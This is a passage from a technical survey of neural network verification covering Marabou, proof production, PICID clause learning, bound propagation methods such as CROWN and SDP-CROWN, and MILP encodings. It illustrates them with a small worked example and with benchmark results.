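Marabou also uses the cost function to choose the split, picking the activation with the largest estimated effect on the cost. Each node takes several LP solves instead of one, but Marabou chooses better splits and finds counterexamples earlier. According to the Marabou 2.0 paper, DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure, and it is now the default. Users can run it on Marabou's own simplex engine or on an external LP solver, which can be faster but requires a commercial licence.

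### Bound tightening at every node

Splitting on one neuron often narrows the ranges of others and makes some of them stable. Marabou therefore recomputes bounds whenever the search reaches a new state and uses them immediately. It has seven methods for computing bounds. The default is DeepPoly/CROWN, a form of bound propagation, and four of the others call an external LP solver.

The preprocessor also tightens bounds before the search starts and removes any ReLU that turns out to be stable. In the first version of Marabou, this pass could itself become the bottleneck, and a better data structure made it about 60 times faster. (Sigmoid and tanh have no linear pieces to split on, so Marabou refines linear approximations of them instead.)

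Bound propagation requires the layers of the network, but a query contains only a set of constraints. Marabou reconstructs the layers from the constraints where it can, so users can also describe systems that don't fit a standard network file. One such system is Decima, a cluster scheduler built on a graph neural network. Marabou checked whether users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. It proved that they couldn't for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found violations in some.

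### Handing the query to Gurobi

Marabou also has an optional mode that bypasses its own search. It preprocesses the query and tightens the bounds as usual, then translates the query into a single MILP and passes it to Gurobi. The MILP encodes piecewise-linear activations exactly but uses only a convex relaxation for other nonlinear functions. The mode exists because Gurobi and Marabou's search treat activations differently and do well on different queries, even when both start from the same bounds.

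Marabou can divide a query into independent parts and solve them on several processors. By default, it splits the input ranges when there are at most ten inputs. Alternatively, all processors can work on the same query with different random seeds, which makes use of the randomness in DeepSoI.

### Proof trees

When a query has no counterexample, Marabou can produce a proof tree with the same shape as its search tree. Each internal node records a split, and each leaf contains a Farkas certificate. Unlike the certificates in the previous section, these list multipliers only for the equations, as a vector w.

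The checker uses w to combine the equations into a single equation, Σ cj·xj = 0. It then computes the largest value the left-hand side can take, using the upper bound of each variable whose coefficient is positive and the lower bound of each variable whose coefficient is negative. If that value is below zero, the equation can't hold and the leaf has no solution.

Consider the leaf where s ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0, and therefore p ≤ 0 and q ≤ 0. The vector w = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1) combines the five equations above into

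2·x1 + p + q − y = 0.

The left-hand side is at most 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the solver closes the leaf. In ordinary notation, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2 < 2.5. At the root, p and q could each be as large as 4, so the same combination would have an upper bound of 7.5, which doesn't rule out a solution.

Some bounds depend on an activation function as well as the equations. For example, if b = ReLU(t) and t ≤ 2, then b ≤ 2. The proof records each such step as a lemma, with a rule for the ReLU step and, if needed, a Farkas vector for the bound on t.

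### Why proofs grow, and how to shrink them

A tree with N splits has N + 1 leaves, and the proof needs a separate vector for each leaf, plus the lemmas learned at each node. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. An encoding or a set of bounds that reduces the number of splits therefore also makes the proof smaller.

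Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, counted an average of 302,021 vectors per proof on ACAS Xu. Of the 180 queries, 57 failed because they exceeded the 16 GB of memory.

Their remedy is to delete lemmas in two steps. They first trace which lemmas each leaf depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and drop the rest. They then use the slack in the remaining proofs to remove more. In the small example, the leaf with s ≤ 0 needs only the equation a + b − y = 0, whose left-hand side is at most 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Suppose the bound b ≤ 2 came from a lemma and the original query had only b ≤ 2.4. Without the lemma, the total would be −0.1, which is still negative, so the lemma is unnecessary.

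The best-performing version of the method made proofs 37 to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark. On ACAS Xu, the average fell from 302,021 to 53,145 vectors, and checking time fell from 66 to 8 seconds. Verification took 7 to 20% longer on most benchmarks. Since the method can't remove leaves, over 80% of the original ACAS Xu vectors must have been unnecessary lemmas.

Tracing dependencies without using the slack eliminated all the memory failures on ACAS Xu, which let Marabou solve 151 queries instead of 123. The more thorough version, which uses the slack, solved only 140.

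Deleting lemmas does not remove any splits from the proof tree. Elboher and colleagues propose shrinking the tree by verifying a smaller network. An existing tool, CORA, creates this network by merging neurons with similar bounds and adding an interval to the next layer to cover the error. The proof has two parts, one showing that the property holds for the smaller network and one showing that the smaller network covers every behaviour of the original. A proof-producing verifier such as Marabou can already supply the first part. Elboher and colleagues provide proof rules for the second but have not yet implemented or tested the method.

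### Learning clauses from conflicts

Marabou 2.0 splits and backtracks but, unlike modern SAT solvers, doesn't learn from the subproblems it closes. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, a SAT solver adds a clause that forbids that combination everywhere in the search. Shorter clauses rule out more of the search space. For neural networks, the choices are the phases of the ReLUs.

NeuralSAT, a separate verifier from Marabou, also applies this idea. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents it as an SMT solver with one Boolean variable for the phase of each neuron. When the theory solver finds the chosen phases inconsistent with the network and the negated property, NeuralSAT learns a clause and backtracks. It occasionally restarts the search but keeps the learned clauses. The theory solver combines LP solving with a polytope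 abstraction, which over-approximates the network's behaviour by a region with flat sides (*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, 2024).

PICID, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, brings clause learning to Marabou. It uses CaDiCaL, an established SAT solver, for the Boolean search and Marabou as the theory solver. Through a standard interface, CaDiCaL sends Marabou the phases it has chosen, and Marabou returns the phases that follow from them and any conflicts it finds. PICID combines Marabou's heuristic with one from SAT solving to choose the next neuron.

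PICID derives its clauses from Farkas vectors. When Marabou closes a subproblem, PICID checks where each bound used in the proof comes from. If the bound comes from a split, PICID adds the negation of that split choice to the clause. If it comes from a lemma, PICID processes the lemma's proof in the same way. Bounds from the original query add nothing to the clause.

Suppose the search in the small example has chosen s ≥ 0 and then t ≤ 0. The second choice implies b ≤ 0, so the left side of the equation a + b − y = 0 is at most 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 and cannot equal 0. Of the bounds used here, only b ≤ 0 depends on a choice. PICID therefore learns that the second neuron must be active, whatever the phase of the first. Negating the whole path would give a weaker clause, "the first neuron is inactive or the second is active".

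A different proof of the same conflict would also have produced the weaker clause. The equations can be combined into x1 + x2 + p + b − y = 0, whose left-hand side is also at most −0.5, but this bound relies on both p ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0, so both choices enter the clause. Because the strength of a learned clause depends on its proof, PICID minimises proofs, as fewer lemmas tend to mean fewer choices in the clause.

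### How much PICID gains

Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four benchmarks from the annual verification competition, with networks of 64 to 1,024 neurons. The time limit was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and the digit classifiers (MNIST_FC) and 30 minutes for the other two. The baseline was Marabou in proof-producing mode, extended to write proofs in Alethe, a standard proof format for SMT solvers. An independent program, Carcara, checked the proofs in exact arithmetic. The table gives average times over the queries that every method solved and that have no counterexample.

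| Benchmark | Queries | Solved: baseline | Solved: PICID | Solved: PICID, 16 cores | Time: baseline | Time: PICID | Time: PICID, 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 122 | 137 | 155 | 522 s | 226 s | 128 s |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 20 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 174 s | 64 s | 30 s |
| SAFENLP (language) | 1,080 | 780 | 866 | 895 | 94 s | 19 s | 9 s |
| MNIST_FC | 540 | 201 | 234 | 269 | 343 s | 75 s | 50 s |

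On a single core, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster than the baseline on these queries. Writing Alethe proofs slows the baseline, which explains part of the difference. Compared with Marabou using its native proof format, PICID was 1.6 to 3.9 times faster. Using sixteen cores roughly halved PICID's time at best, perhaps because the parallel workers don't share the clauses they learn.

On queries with a counterexample, PICID ran at between 0.66 and 2.9 times the baseline's speed. On MNIST_FC, single-core PICID found 25 counterexamples, while the baseline found 36. Learned clauses help most when the solver has to rule out the entire search space, but a solver can find a counterexample early without learning any.

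NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries and took 49 seconds on average, compared with 226 for PICID. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, with NeuralSAT in fourth place. Marabou did not take part. But NeuralSAT's proofs are harder to check. Only 58 of its 135 ACAS Xu results without a counterexample ended with a validated proof, compared with 94 of 95 for PICID. NeuralSAT's checker also relies on a floating-point MILP solver, so it is subject to the same rounding errors as the verifier. General SMT solvers can also produce detailed proofs, but cvc5, a leading one, solved no ACAS Xu query in two hours.

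The certificates exposed mistakes. On one control-system query, PICID reported that no counterexample existed, although Marabou had found one. The proof had gaps at the steps where Marabou's check of the Farkas vector had failed, which showed where the search could be wrong. Carcara rejected two other proofs outright, but more than 99% of PICID's proofs passed.

### What the proofs leave out

Proofs do not yet cover preprocessing. If the preprocessor settles a query by itself, there is no proof. This happened for 46 of the 246 SAFENLP queries that PICID proved on one core. For other queries, the proof starts from the preprocessed constraints, so a mistake in simplifying the network would go unnoticed.

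PICID also omits the symbolic bound propagation that Marabou normally runs at every node, because those bounds are hard to prove in the same detail. Isac and colleagues say this is why PICID doesn't scale as well as the leading verifiers. The user has to choose between a fast search and one in which an independent program can check every step. PICID handles only ReLU networks so far, although extending it to other piecewise-linear activations should be straightforward.

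### Reusing conflicts between queries

Many applications involve a series of similar queries about one network. To find the largest safe change to an image, for instance, a user runs the verifier repeatedly with different limits. Solvers normally start from scratch each time. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) extended Marabou to reuse conflicts learned in earlier queries.

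Inheriting clauses from an earlier query is sound if the later query refines it. Both must concern the same network, and the earlier query must allow every input and forbidden output that the later one allows. Any combination of phases that was impossible in the earlier query is then also impossible in the later one. At each node, CaDiCaL checks the current phases against the inherited clauses and either closes the node or fixes further phases.

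The method was tested on three tasks:

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Largest safe change to a digit image (1,000 images) | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved |
| Verification by splitting the input region (491 queries) | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved |
| Smallest set of pixels that fixes a classifier's answer (70 images) | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels |

The first task uses binary search, so after a successful proof the next query always covers a larger region, and the conflicts from the proof no longer apply. Only conflicts from a query that ended without a proof can be reused. The verifier recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image, and inherited conflicts closed a node or fixed a phase only about eight times. The average time still fell by 26%, because closing a node near the top of the tree can avoid a large part of the search.

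When the verifier splits an input region, each half is a refinement of that region, so it inherits the conflicts learned there and on the larger regions before it. Conflicts do not carry over from one half to the other. The input-splitting task had the largest gain from reusing conflicts, a factor of 1.92. The task came from a procedure that trains and verifies a safety certificate for spacecraft docking, and the figures exclude 189 queries that needed no splitting. In the pixel task, the final sets were almost the same size with and without reuse, but after about 20 seconds the version with reuse tended to reach small sets sooner.

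## Computing the neuron bounds that the encoding needs

A verifier needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input to every ReLU before it can write the big-M encoding. The signs of l and u determine which neurons need a binary variable, and their magnitudes determine M. The verifier computes the bounds in layer order because each layer's bounds depend on those of the layers before it. For example, loose bounds in the second layer enlarge the triangle relaxations there, which loosens the bounds in the third layer and leaves more of its neurons unstable.

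Methods for computing neuron bounds range from a single pass through the network to solving two mixed-integer programs per neuron. Adding one neuron to the small example is enough to compare them. As before, x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], s = x1 + x2, t = x1 − x2, a = ReLU(s), b = ReLU(t) and y = a + b. The new neuron is a ReLU in a second hidden layer, with input r = y − 2.5. The true maximum of y is 2, so r never exceeds −0.5 and the neuron is always inactive. If the verifier can prove that y ≤ 2.5, the neuron needs no binary variable.

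### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation (IBP), computes the range of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. The lower bound uses the opposite choices. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. In the example, a and b lie in [0, 2], so y lies in [0, 4] and the upper bound on r is 1.5, which makes the new neuron appear unstable.

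The method computes two numbers per neuron in one forward pass. It is exact in the first layer if the inputs vary independently over a box. Plate and colleagues point out that in later layers it ignores dependencies between neurons, such as the one that keeps a and b from both reaching 2.

The width of a neuron's range is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 10, the ranges can widen tenfold per layer, even if the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel in the real network.

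Interval bounds remain popular because they are simple. Their formulas contain only affine maps and max(·, 0), so one can differentiate them like the network itself. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) uses this property to penalise loose bounds directly during training, which can produce a network that is easier to encode.

### DeepPoly and CROWN

DeepPoly and CROWN propagate linear functions instead of numbers. Different groups developed them, but Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, note that they use the same relaxations and therefore give the same bounds. Each unstable ReLU lies between two lines,

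αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. For a stable neuron, both lines coincide with the function. To find an upper bound on a neuron's input, the algorithm works backwards:

1. Write the input as a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.
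2. Replace each output with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
3. Substitute the affine map of that layer, and repeat from step 2 until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Maximise the resulting function A·x + c over the input box. If the box has centre x̂ and half-widths ε, the maximum is A·x̂ + |A|·ε + c.

A lower bound uses the opposite line in step 2 and a minus sign before |A|·ε. In the example,

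y = a + b ≤ (s + 2)/2 + (t + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound falls from 4 to 3 because x2 cancels when the algorithm substitutes s and t. Interval arithmetic replaces a and b with numbers before anything can cancel. But the upper bound on r is now 0.5, so the neuron still appears unstable.

According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), one backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation, and the algorithm can handle any function that can be bounded above and below by lines that are quick to compute. For the absolute value, for example, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives the lower line as αz, with α between −1 and 1.

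Step 2 needs l and u for every earlier layer, so one pass is not enough. The tightest way to get them is to run a separate backward pass from each layer to the input. The total number of layers crossed therefore grows with the square of the depth, and each pass carries a row of coefficients for every neuron it bounds.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a tool that avoids some of this work. Luna first runs interval arithmetic on the whole network. It then skips the backward pass for the first layer, where the intervals are already exact, and for any layer without unstable neurons. A variant called CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for all hidden layers and runs only the final backward pass, which takes less computation but gives looser bounds.

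### α-CROWN

CROWN usually sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. This rule doesn't suit every output. In the example, slopes of 0 give y ≥ 0, which is exact. For the other output, y' = a + b − x1, slopes α1 and α2 give

y' ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2,

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the square is −|α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|. All four combinations of 0 and 1 give −1. With both slopes at ½, the bound is 0, the true minimum.

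*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore optimises the slopes by gradient methods, an approach now known as α-CROWN. At each step, the algorithm computes the bound, differentiates it with respect to the slopes, moves them in the direction that tightens the bound, and returns any that leave the interval [0, 1] to it. If both slopes in the example start at 0 and rise by 0.25 per step, the bound on y' improves from −1 to −0.5 and then to 0. The verifier can stop at any point because every choice of slopes gives a valid bound.

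The lower slopes also affect upper bounds whenever a neuron has a negative coefficient in the expression being bounded. The best slopes for the lower and upper bounds usually differ, so Luna optimises each set in a separate run.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) counts T optimisation steps as T extra full backward passes, with DeepPoly as the case T = 0. Improving the hidden layers' bounds as well requires repeating the passes for those layers at each step. Ideally, every neuron would have its own set of slopes for all the neurons in earlier layers. In a network with six hidden layers of 256 unstable neurons each, this would require about 983,000 slopes for the hidden layers' lower bounds alone. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which extends the method to branch and bound, shares one set among all the neurons of a layer, reducing the number to 3,840.

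Luna optimises all slopes together to improve the output bound. The optimiser may loosen a hidden neuron's bound if doing so improves the output bound, and the looser bound can make later neurons unstable. Luna prevents this by using the best bound found so far for each hidden neuron.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, on 11 benchmark sets with 20 steps each. On CPUs, Luna's output bounds were on average tighter on five sets, equal on four and less than 0.3% looser on two. With a GPU, Luna was typically two to three times as fast. But small networks may not benefit from a GPU. On ACAS Xu, Luna averaged 1.4 seconds on CPUs and 3.9 seconds on a GPU server. The experiment did not test how many properties a complete verifier could prove with these bounds.

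### Linear programs, and when bound propagation can beat them

LP-based tightening minimises and then maximises a neuron's input over the LP relaxation of all earlier layers. This requires two LPs per neuron, so a network with 1,536 ReLUs needs up to 3,072 LPs, and they get larger with depth. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that the method scales badly with network size and that its results depend on the quality of the initial interval bounds.

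*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes CROWN as a greedy algorithm for solving the LP relaxation. If both methods use the same l and u for the earlier neurons, CROWN can't give a tighter bound than the LP, whatever slopes it uses. With the best slopes, the two bounds are equal, because the slopes correspond to the dual variables of the LP, as Xu and colleagues explain. CROWN's preset slopes can also be sufficient. For example, the upper bound on y uses only upper lines, so the preset slopes don't matter and both methods give 3.

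The comparison changes if l and u can change during optimisation. An LP treats them as constants, since making them variables would make the upper line nonlinear. In α-CROWN, the bounds of the hidden layers depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so the optimiser can shrink the triangles while it improves the output bound. Xu and colleagues plotted an example in which the LP bound was far tighter than that of CROWN with preset slopes, but α-CROWN soon produced a tighter bound than the LP. When they built a new LP from the optimised hidden-layer bounds, the LP was again slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

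So α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than an LP built on loose bounds, as in most earlier complete verifiers. It cannot give tighter bounds than a verifier that solves the two LPs for every neuron in layer order, since each of those LPs already gives the best bound that triangle relaxations allow. Zhao and colleagues identify this limit with the "convex relaxation barrier" of the 2019 paper, but α-CROWN comes close to it on a GPU with far less computation. In their entry for *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the developers of α,β-CROWN used a mixed-integer solver to tighten bounds for some neurons, but not an LP solver. Their reason was that α-CROWN can outperform a typical LP verifier when it optimises the hidden layers' bounds jointly with the output bound.

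### One or two mixed-integer programs per neuron

To get past this limit without adding constraints that join several neurons, the verifier has to keep the binary variables. It then computes the exact minimum and maximum of each neuron's input using the full big-M encoding of the earlier layers. In the example, the maximum of r is −0.5, so the new neuron is inactive.

| Method | Range of y | Range of y' | Upper bound on r | Cost |
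|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 4] | [−1, 5] | 1.5 | one forward pass |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | [0, 3] | [−1, 2] | 0.5 | one backward pass per layer |
| α-CROWN | [0, 3] | [0, 2] | 0.5 | the same passes again at every step |
| LP | [0, 3] | [0, 2] | 0.5 | two LPs per neuron |
| MILP | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | −0.5 | one or two MILPs per neuron |

The solver often doesn't need to finish maximising r. As it searches, it maintains a proven upper bound on r, which falls over time. Once this bound reaches 0, the neuron is proven inactive, and the verifier can skip both the rest of the search and the minimisation. The verifier can also stop the solver after a fixed time and keep the best bound proven so far, which is valid but looser. Running a faster bounding method first saves time, because the neurons it proves stable need no solver calls.

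### The rolling-horizon experiment

These programs become intractable in deep networks because each one contains all the earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues limited each program to a window of consecutive layers. For example, to bound a neuron in layer 4 with a two-layer window, they encoded only layers 3 and 4 and let the outputs of layer 2 take any values within their known bounds. The window then moved forward one layer at a time. A short window makes the programs smaller but loses the dependencies between neurons that come from earlier layers.

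They tested the method on digit classifiers with 256 ReLUs in each hidden layer. After computing the bounds, they passed the whole problem to Gurobi, with a total limit of 20 minutes per instance. The table gives averages over the 85 instances left after they removed five on which α-CROWN failed with an error. "LP bound" is the bound from the LP relaxation of the final problem. This bound proves the property only if it isn't negative.

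| Source of bounds | Unstable neurons | Width of range | LP bound | Solved | Time for bounds | Time for final MILP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | −25,232 | 37 | 3.5 s | 708.6 s | 712.1 s |
| CROWN | 302 | 96.2 | −1,169 | 62 | 3.5 s | 345.9 s | 349.4 s |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 53.5 | −578 | 61 | 4.9 s | 340.7 s | 345.7 s |
| MILPs, all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | −0.64 | 79 | 121.2 s | 81.1 s | 202.3 s |
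| MILPs, rolling window | 102 | 12.4 | −24.8 | 80 | 90.2 s | 64.7 s | 154.9 s |

With short time limits, the three fast methods solved more instances. With longer limits, the tighter bounds saved more time than they took to compute. The rolling window also solved three instances that had been difficult for the best complete verifiers. It took less than five minutes on one that no verifier in the annual competition had solved.

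Moderately tighter bounds made almost no difference. α-CROWN nearly halved CROWN's average range, but it solved one fewer instance and shortened the final solve by only about five seconds. The large gain came when the MILPs cut the number of unstable neurons by about two thirds compared with CROWN. The rolling window gave a slightly smaller average range than encoding all the earlier layers, even though the full encoding should give the tightest bounds. This is probably because the larger MILPs reached the 30-second limit more often.

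The times also don't reflect a large difference in hardware. The fast methods ran on one GPU, while the MILPs for the bounds ran on 512 processor threads. At 90 seconds per instance, the MILPs used as much as 13 hours of processor time. The ranking could well be different on a single desktop computer.

The window must also span enough layers. On one instance, a two-layer window stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth hidden layers, while a three-layer window stabilised almost as many as the full-depth method. Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat this analysis on other instances.

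### Updating the bounds during the search

Later work has tried to tighten bounds during the search. Each split in branch and bound restricts the possible inputs, so bounds computed at the root become looser than necessary. Marabou recomputes them at every node of the search tree. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) estimates that recomputing bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. GPU-based verifiers therefore usually keep the hidden layers' bounds from the root.

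Zhou and colleagues instead keep the linear functions that CROWN has already computed and shrink the input box. Only step 4 of the algorithm has to run again, which takes 0.3 seconds for the same network. In the small example, CROWN gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so a violation with y > 2.5 would need x1 > 0.5. The verifier can therefore discard the rest of the square. On the remaining box, s and t both lie in [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2], and the upper lines become 0.8·s + 0.4 and 0.8·t + 0.4. Hence

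y ≤ 0.8·(s + t) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which proves the property without a single split.

A more precise version optimises each neuron's bound directly under the new constraints instead of enclosing the remaining inputs in a box. It took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to compute bounds of similar accuracy, even with a limit of ten simplex iterations per LP. In some cases, the complete method reduced the number of subproblems by 96%.

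### What a box leaves out

All the methods so far describe a layer by a separate range for each neuron. Together, the ranges form a box, which usually contains combinations of values that the network can't produce. In the example, the inputs s and t to the first layer of ReLUs lie in the diamond |s| + |t| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2].

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss. Geometric loss arises when the verifier replaces the true set of values entering a layer with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss arises when the linear bound on the layer's output is not the tightest possible over that simpler set. The paper shows that α-CROWN has no functional loss over a box, so all the loss at a layer comes from using the box in place of the true set.

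The box is especially loose for ℓ2 perturbations, which limit the Euclidean distance between the original and the changed input. The allowed inputs form a ball, and the smallest box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners √n·ρ from the centre. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the corners are about 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen et al., 2025) reduces this loss with ideas from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices that can represent how neurons vary together. Full semidefinite verifiers give tight bounds, but their running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, and they are impractical above about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN keeps CROWN's backward pass, changes only the constant term of each linear bound, and adds one parameter λ per layer.

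Suppose the inputs in the small example form a disc of radius 1 instead of a square. Then s and t each range over [−√2, √2], and CROWN gives y ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 2.41. But the pair (s, t) lies in a disc of radius √2. For this disc, SDP-CROWN replaces the constant √2 with

½·(2λ + 1/(2λ)),

which is valid for every λ > 0 and smallest at λ = ½, where it equals 1. The new bound is y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact. The constant has shrunk by a factor of √2, the value of √n in two dimensions.

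On an image classifier with 65,000 neurons, α-CROWN verified 2.5% of the test images against ℓ2 perturbations, and SDP-CROWN verified 63.5%. A crude bound that multiplies together each layer's largest stretching factor verified 47.5%. The network was trained with Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how quickly its output can change and favours both the crude bound and SDP-CROWN.

SDP-CROWN works less well on ordinary networks because of the shape it uses in later layers. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually with tilted axes. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in another whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. If the true ellipsoid is long, thin and diagonal, the enclosing one is much too wide across the thin direction, so geometric loss returns. Functional loss can also occur, because the method takes its slopes from α-CROWN and adjusts only the constant.

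The 2026 version addresses both problems by recording the tilted ellipsoid as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weight matrix, and by optimising the slopes along with the constant. The exact condition for a valid bound would involve a large, dense matrix, so Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition on sums of matrix entries, which a GPU can check quickly, especially for convolutions. The table shows the percentage of images verified on five networks without Lipschitz regularisation. BICCOS combines branch and bound with cutting planes, and both methods that use search had 150 seconds per image. The last column gives the percentage of images on which an attack failed, which is an upper limit on the percentage any verifier can verify.

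| Network | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | With branch and bound | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 3% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Colour images, normal training | 5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| Colour images, CNN-A-Adv | 0.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
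| Colour images, CNN-A-Adv4 | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

Without any search, the affine-image version verified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more of the images than the best earlier method on each network. It took 4 to 25 seconds per image. α-CROWN took two or three seconds, while BICCOS took over 100 seconds and verified far fewer images. On nine networks with Lipschitz regularisation, where the simpler ellipsoids were already nearly tight, the gain over SDP-CROWN was only 2 to 11.5 points.

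These gains do not carry over directly to the more common setting where each pixel may change by up to a fixed amount. There, the allowed inputs already form a box, and α-CROWN's linear bounds are close to the best possible for a method that treats neurons one at a time.

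## Tighter encodings of a single neuron

That limit applies to methods that describe a ReLU only by its input z and output h. A verifier that also uses the range of each variable in the weighted sum z can tighten the encoding without involving any other neuron in the same layer.

Consider a = ReLU(x1 + x2) on the input square [−1, 1]². At the corner x1 = 1, x2 = −1, the sum s = x1 + x2 is 0, so the true output is 0. The triangle relaxation depends on the inputs only through s, and at s = 0 it allows any output up to 1, halfway between the outputs at s = −2 and s = 2. Those two sums occur only at the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, 1), whose midpoint is the centre of the square. Any convex relaxation must therefore allow a = 1 at the centre, but a tighter one can exclude it at the corner, which is not the midpoint of any two other points in the square.

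The big-M relaxation's error grows with the number of inputs. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, consider a neuron that adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1, with n even. When half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the true output is 0, and the tightest convex relaxation also gives 0. The big-M relaxation allows an output as high as n/2, which is 392 for a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of a digit image.

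### One inequality for each subset of inputs

Let z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + c. For each input xi, let pi be the end of its range that minimizes wi·xi and qi the end that maximizes it. If wi is positive, pi is the lower end. Interval arithmetic then bounds z below by l = Σ wi·pi + c and above by u = Σ wi·qi + c.

The encoding of Anderson and colleagues keeps h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the binary variable δ, and replaces the two upper limits on h with a larger family. To build one inequality of the family, choose one of two terms for every input:

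- the x-term, wi·xi − wi·pi·(1 − δ)
- the δ-term, wi·qi·δ

Then h is at most c·δ plus the sum of the chosen terms. There are 2^n ways to choose, one for each subset of inputs that get the x-term.

Every choice gives a valid inequality. If δ = 1, the two terms are wi·xi and wi·qi. Both are at least wi·xi, so the total is at least z, the correct output. If δ = 0, the terms are wi·(xi − pi) and 0. Neither is negative, so the inequality allows the correct output of 0.

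With x-terms for all inputs, the inequality is h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ), and with δ-terms for all inputs it is h ≤ u·δ. These are the two upper limits in the big-M encoding, so the big-M encoding uses two of the 2^n inequalities. For the small example, the full list is short:

| Inputs with the x-term | Limit on a = ReLU(x1 + x2) | Limit on b = ReLU(x1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2·δ | 2·δ |
| x1 | x1 + 1 | x1 + 1 |
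| x2 | x2 + 1 | 1 − x2 |
| x1 and x2 | s + 2·(1 − δ) | t + 2·(1 − δ) |

(Each neuron has its own δ.) Adding a ≤ x2 + 1 and b ≤ 1 − x2 gives

y = a + b ≤ 2.

The bound of 2.5 is the true maximum of y, while the triangle relaxation gives 3. The LP at the root therefore proves y ≤ 2.5 without branching, whereas the big-M encoding needs five nodes. The LP also proves that the second-layer neuron with input r = y − 2.5 is always inactive, which required a MILP in the previous section.

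Anderson and colleagues prove that their formulation is ideal, meaning that no corner of its LP relaxation has a fractional binary variable. The big-M encoding of a has such a corner at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, a = 1 and δ = ½, which the inequality a ≤ x2 + 1 removes. The big-M encoding is ideal only when the neuron has a single input. Anderson and colleagues also prove that if a neuron is unstable and all its weights are non-zero, every inequality in the family is necessary, so no shorter list in the same variables describes the same region. Inputs with zero weight add no inequalities, so a sparse network has far fewer per neuron.

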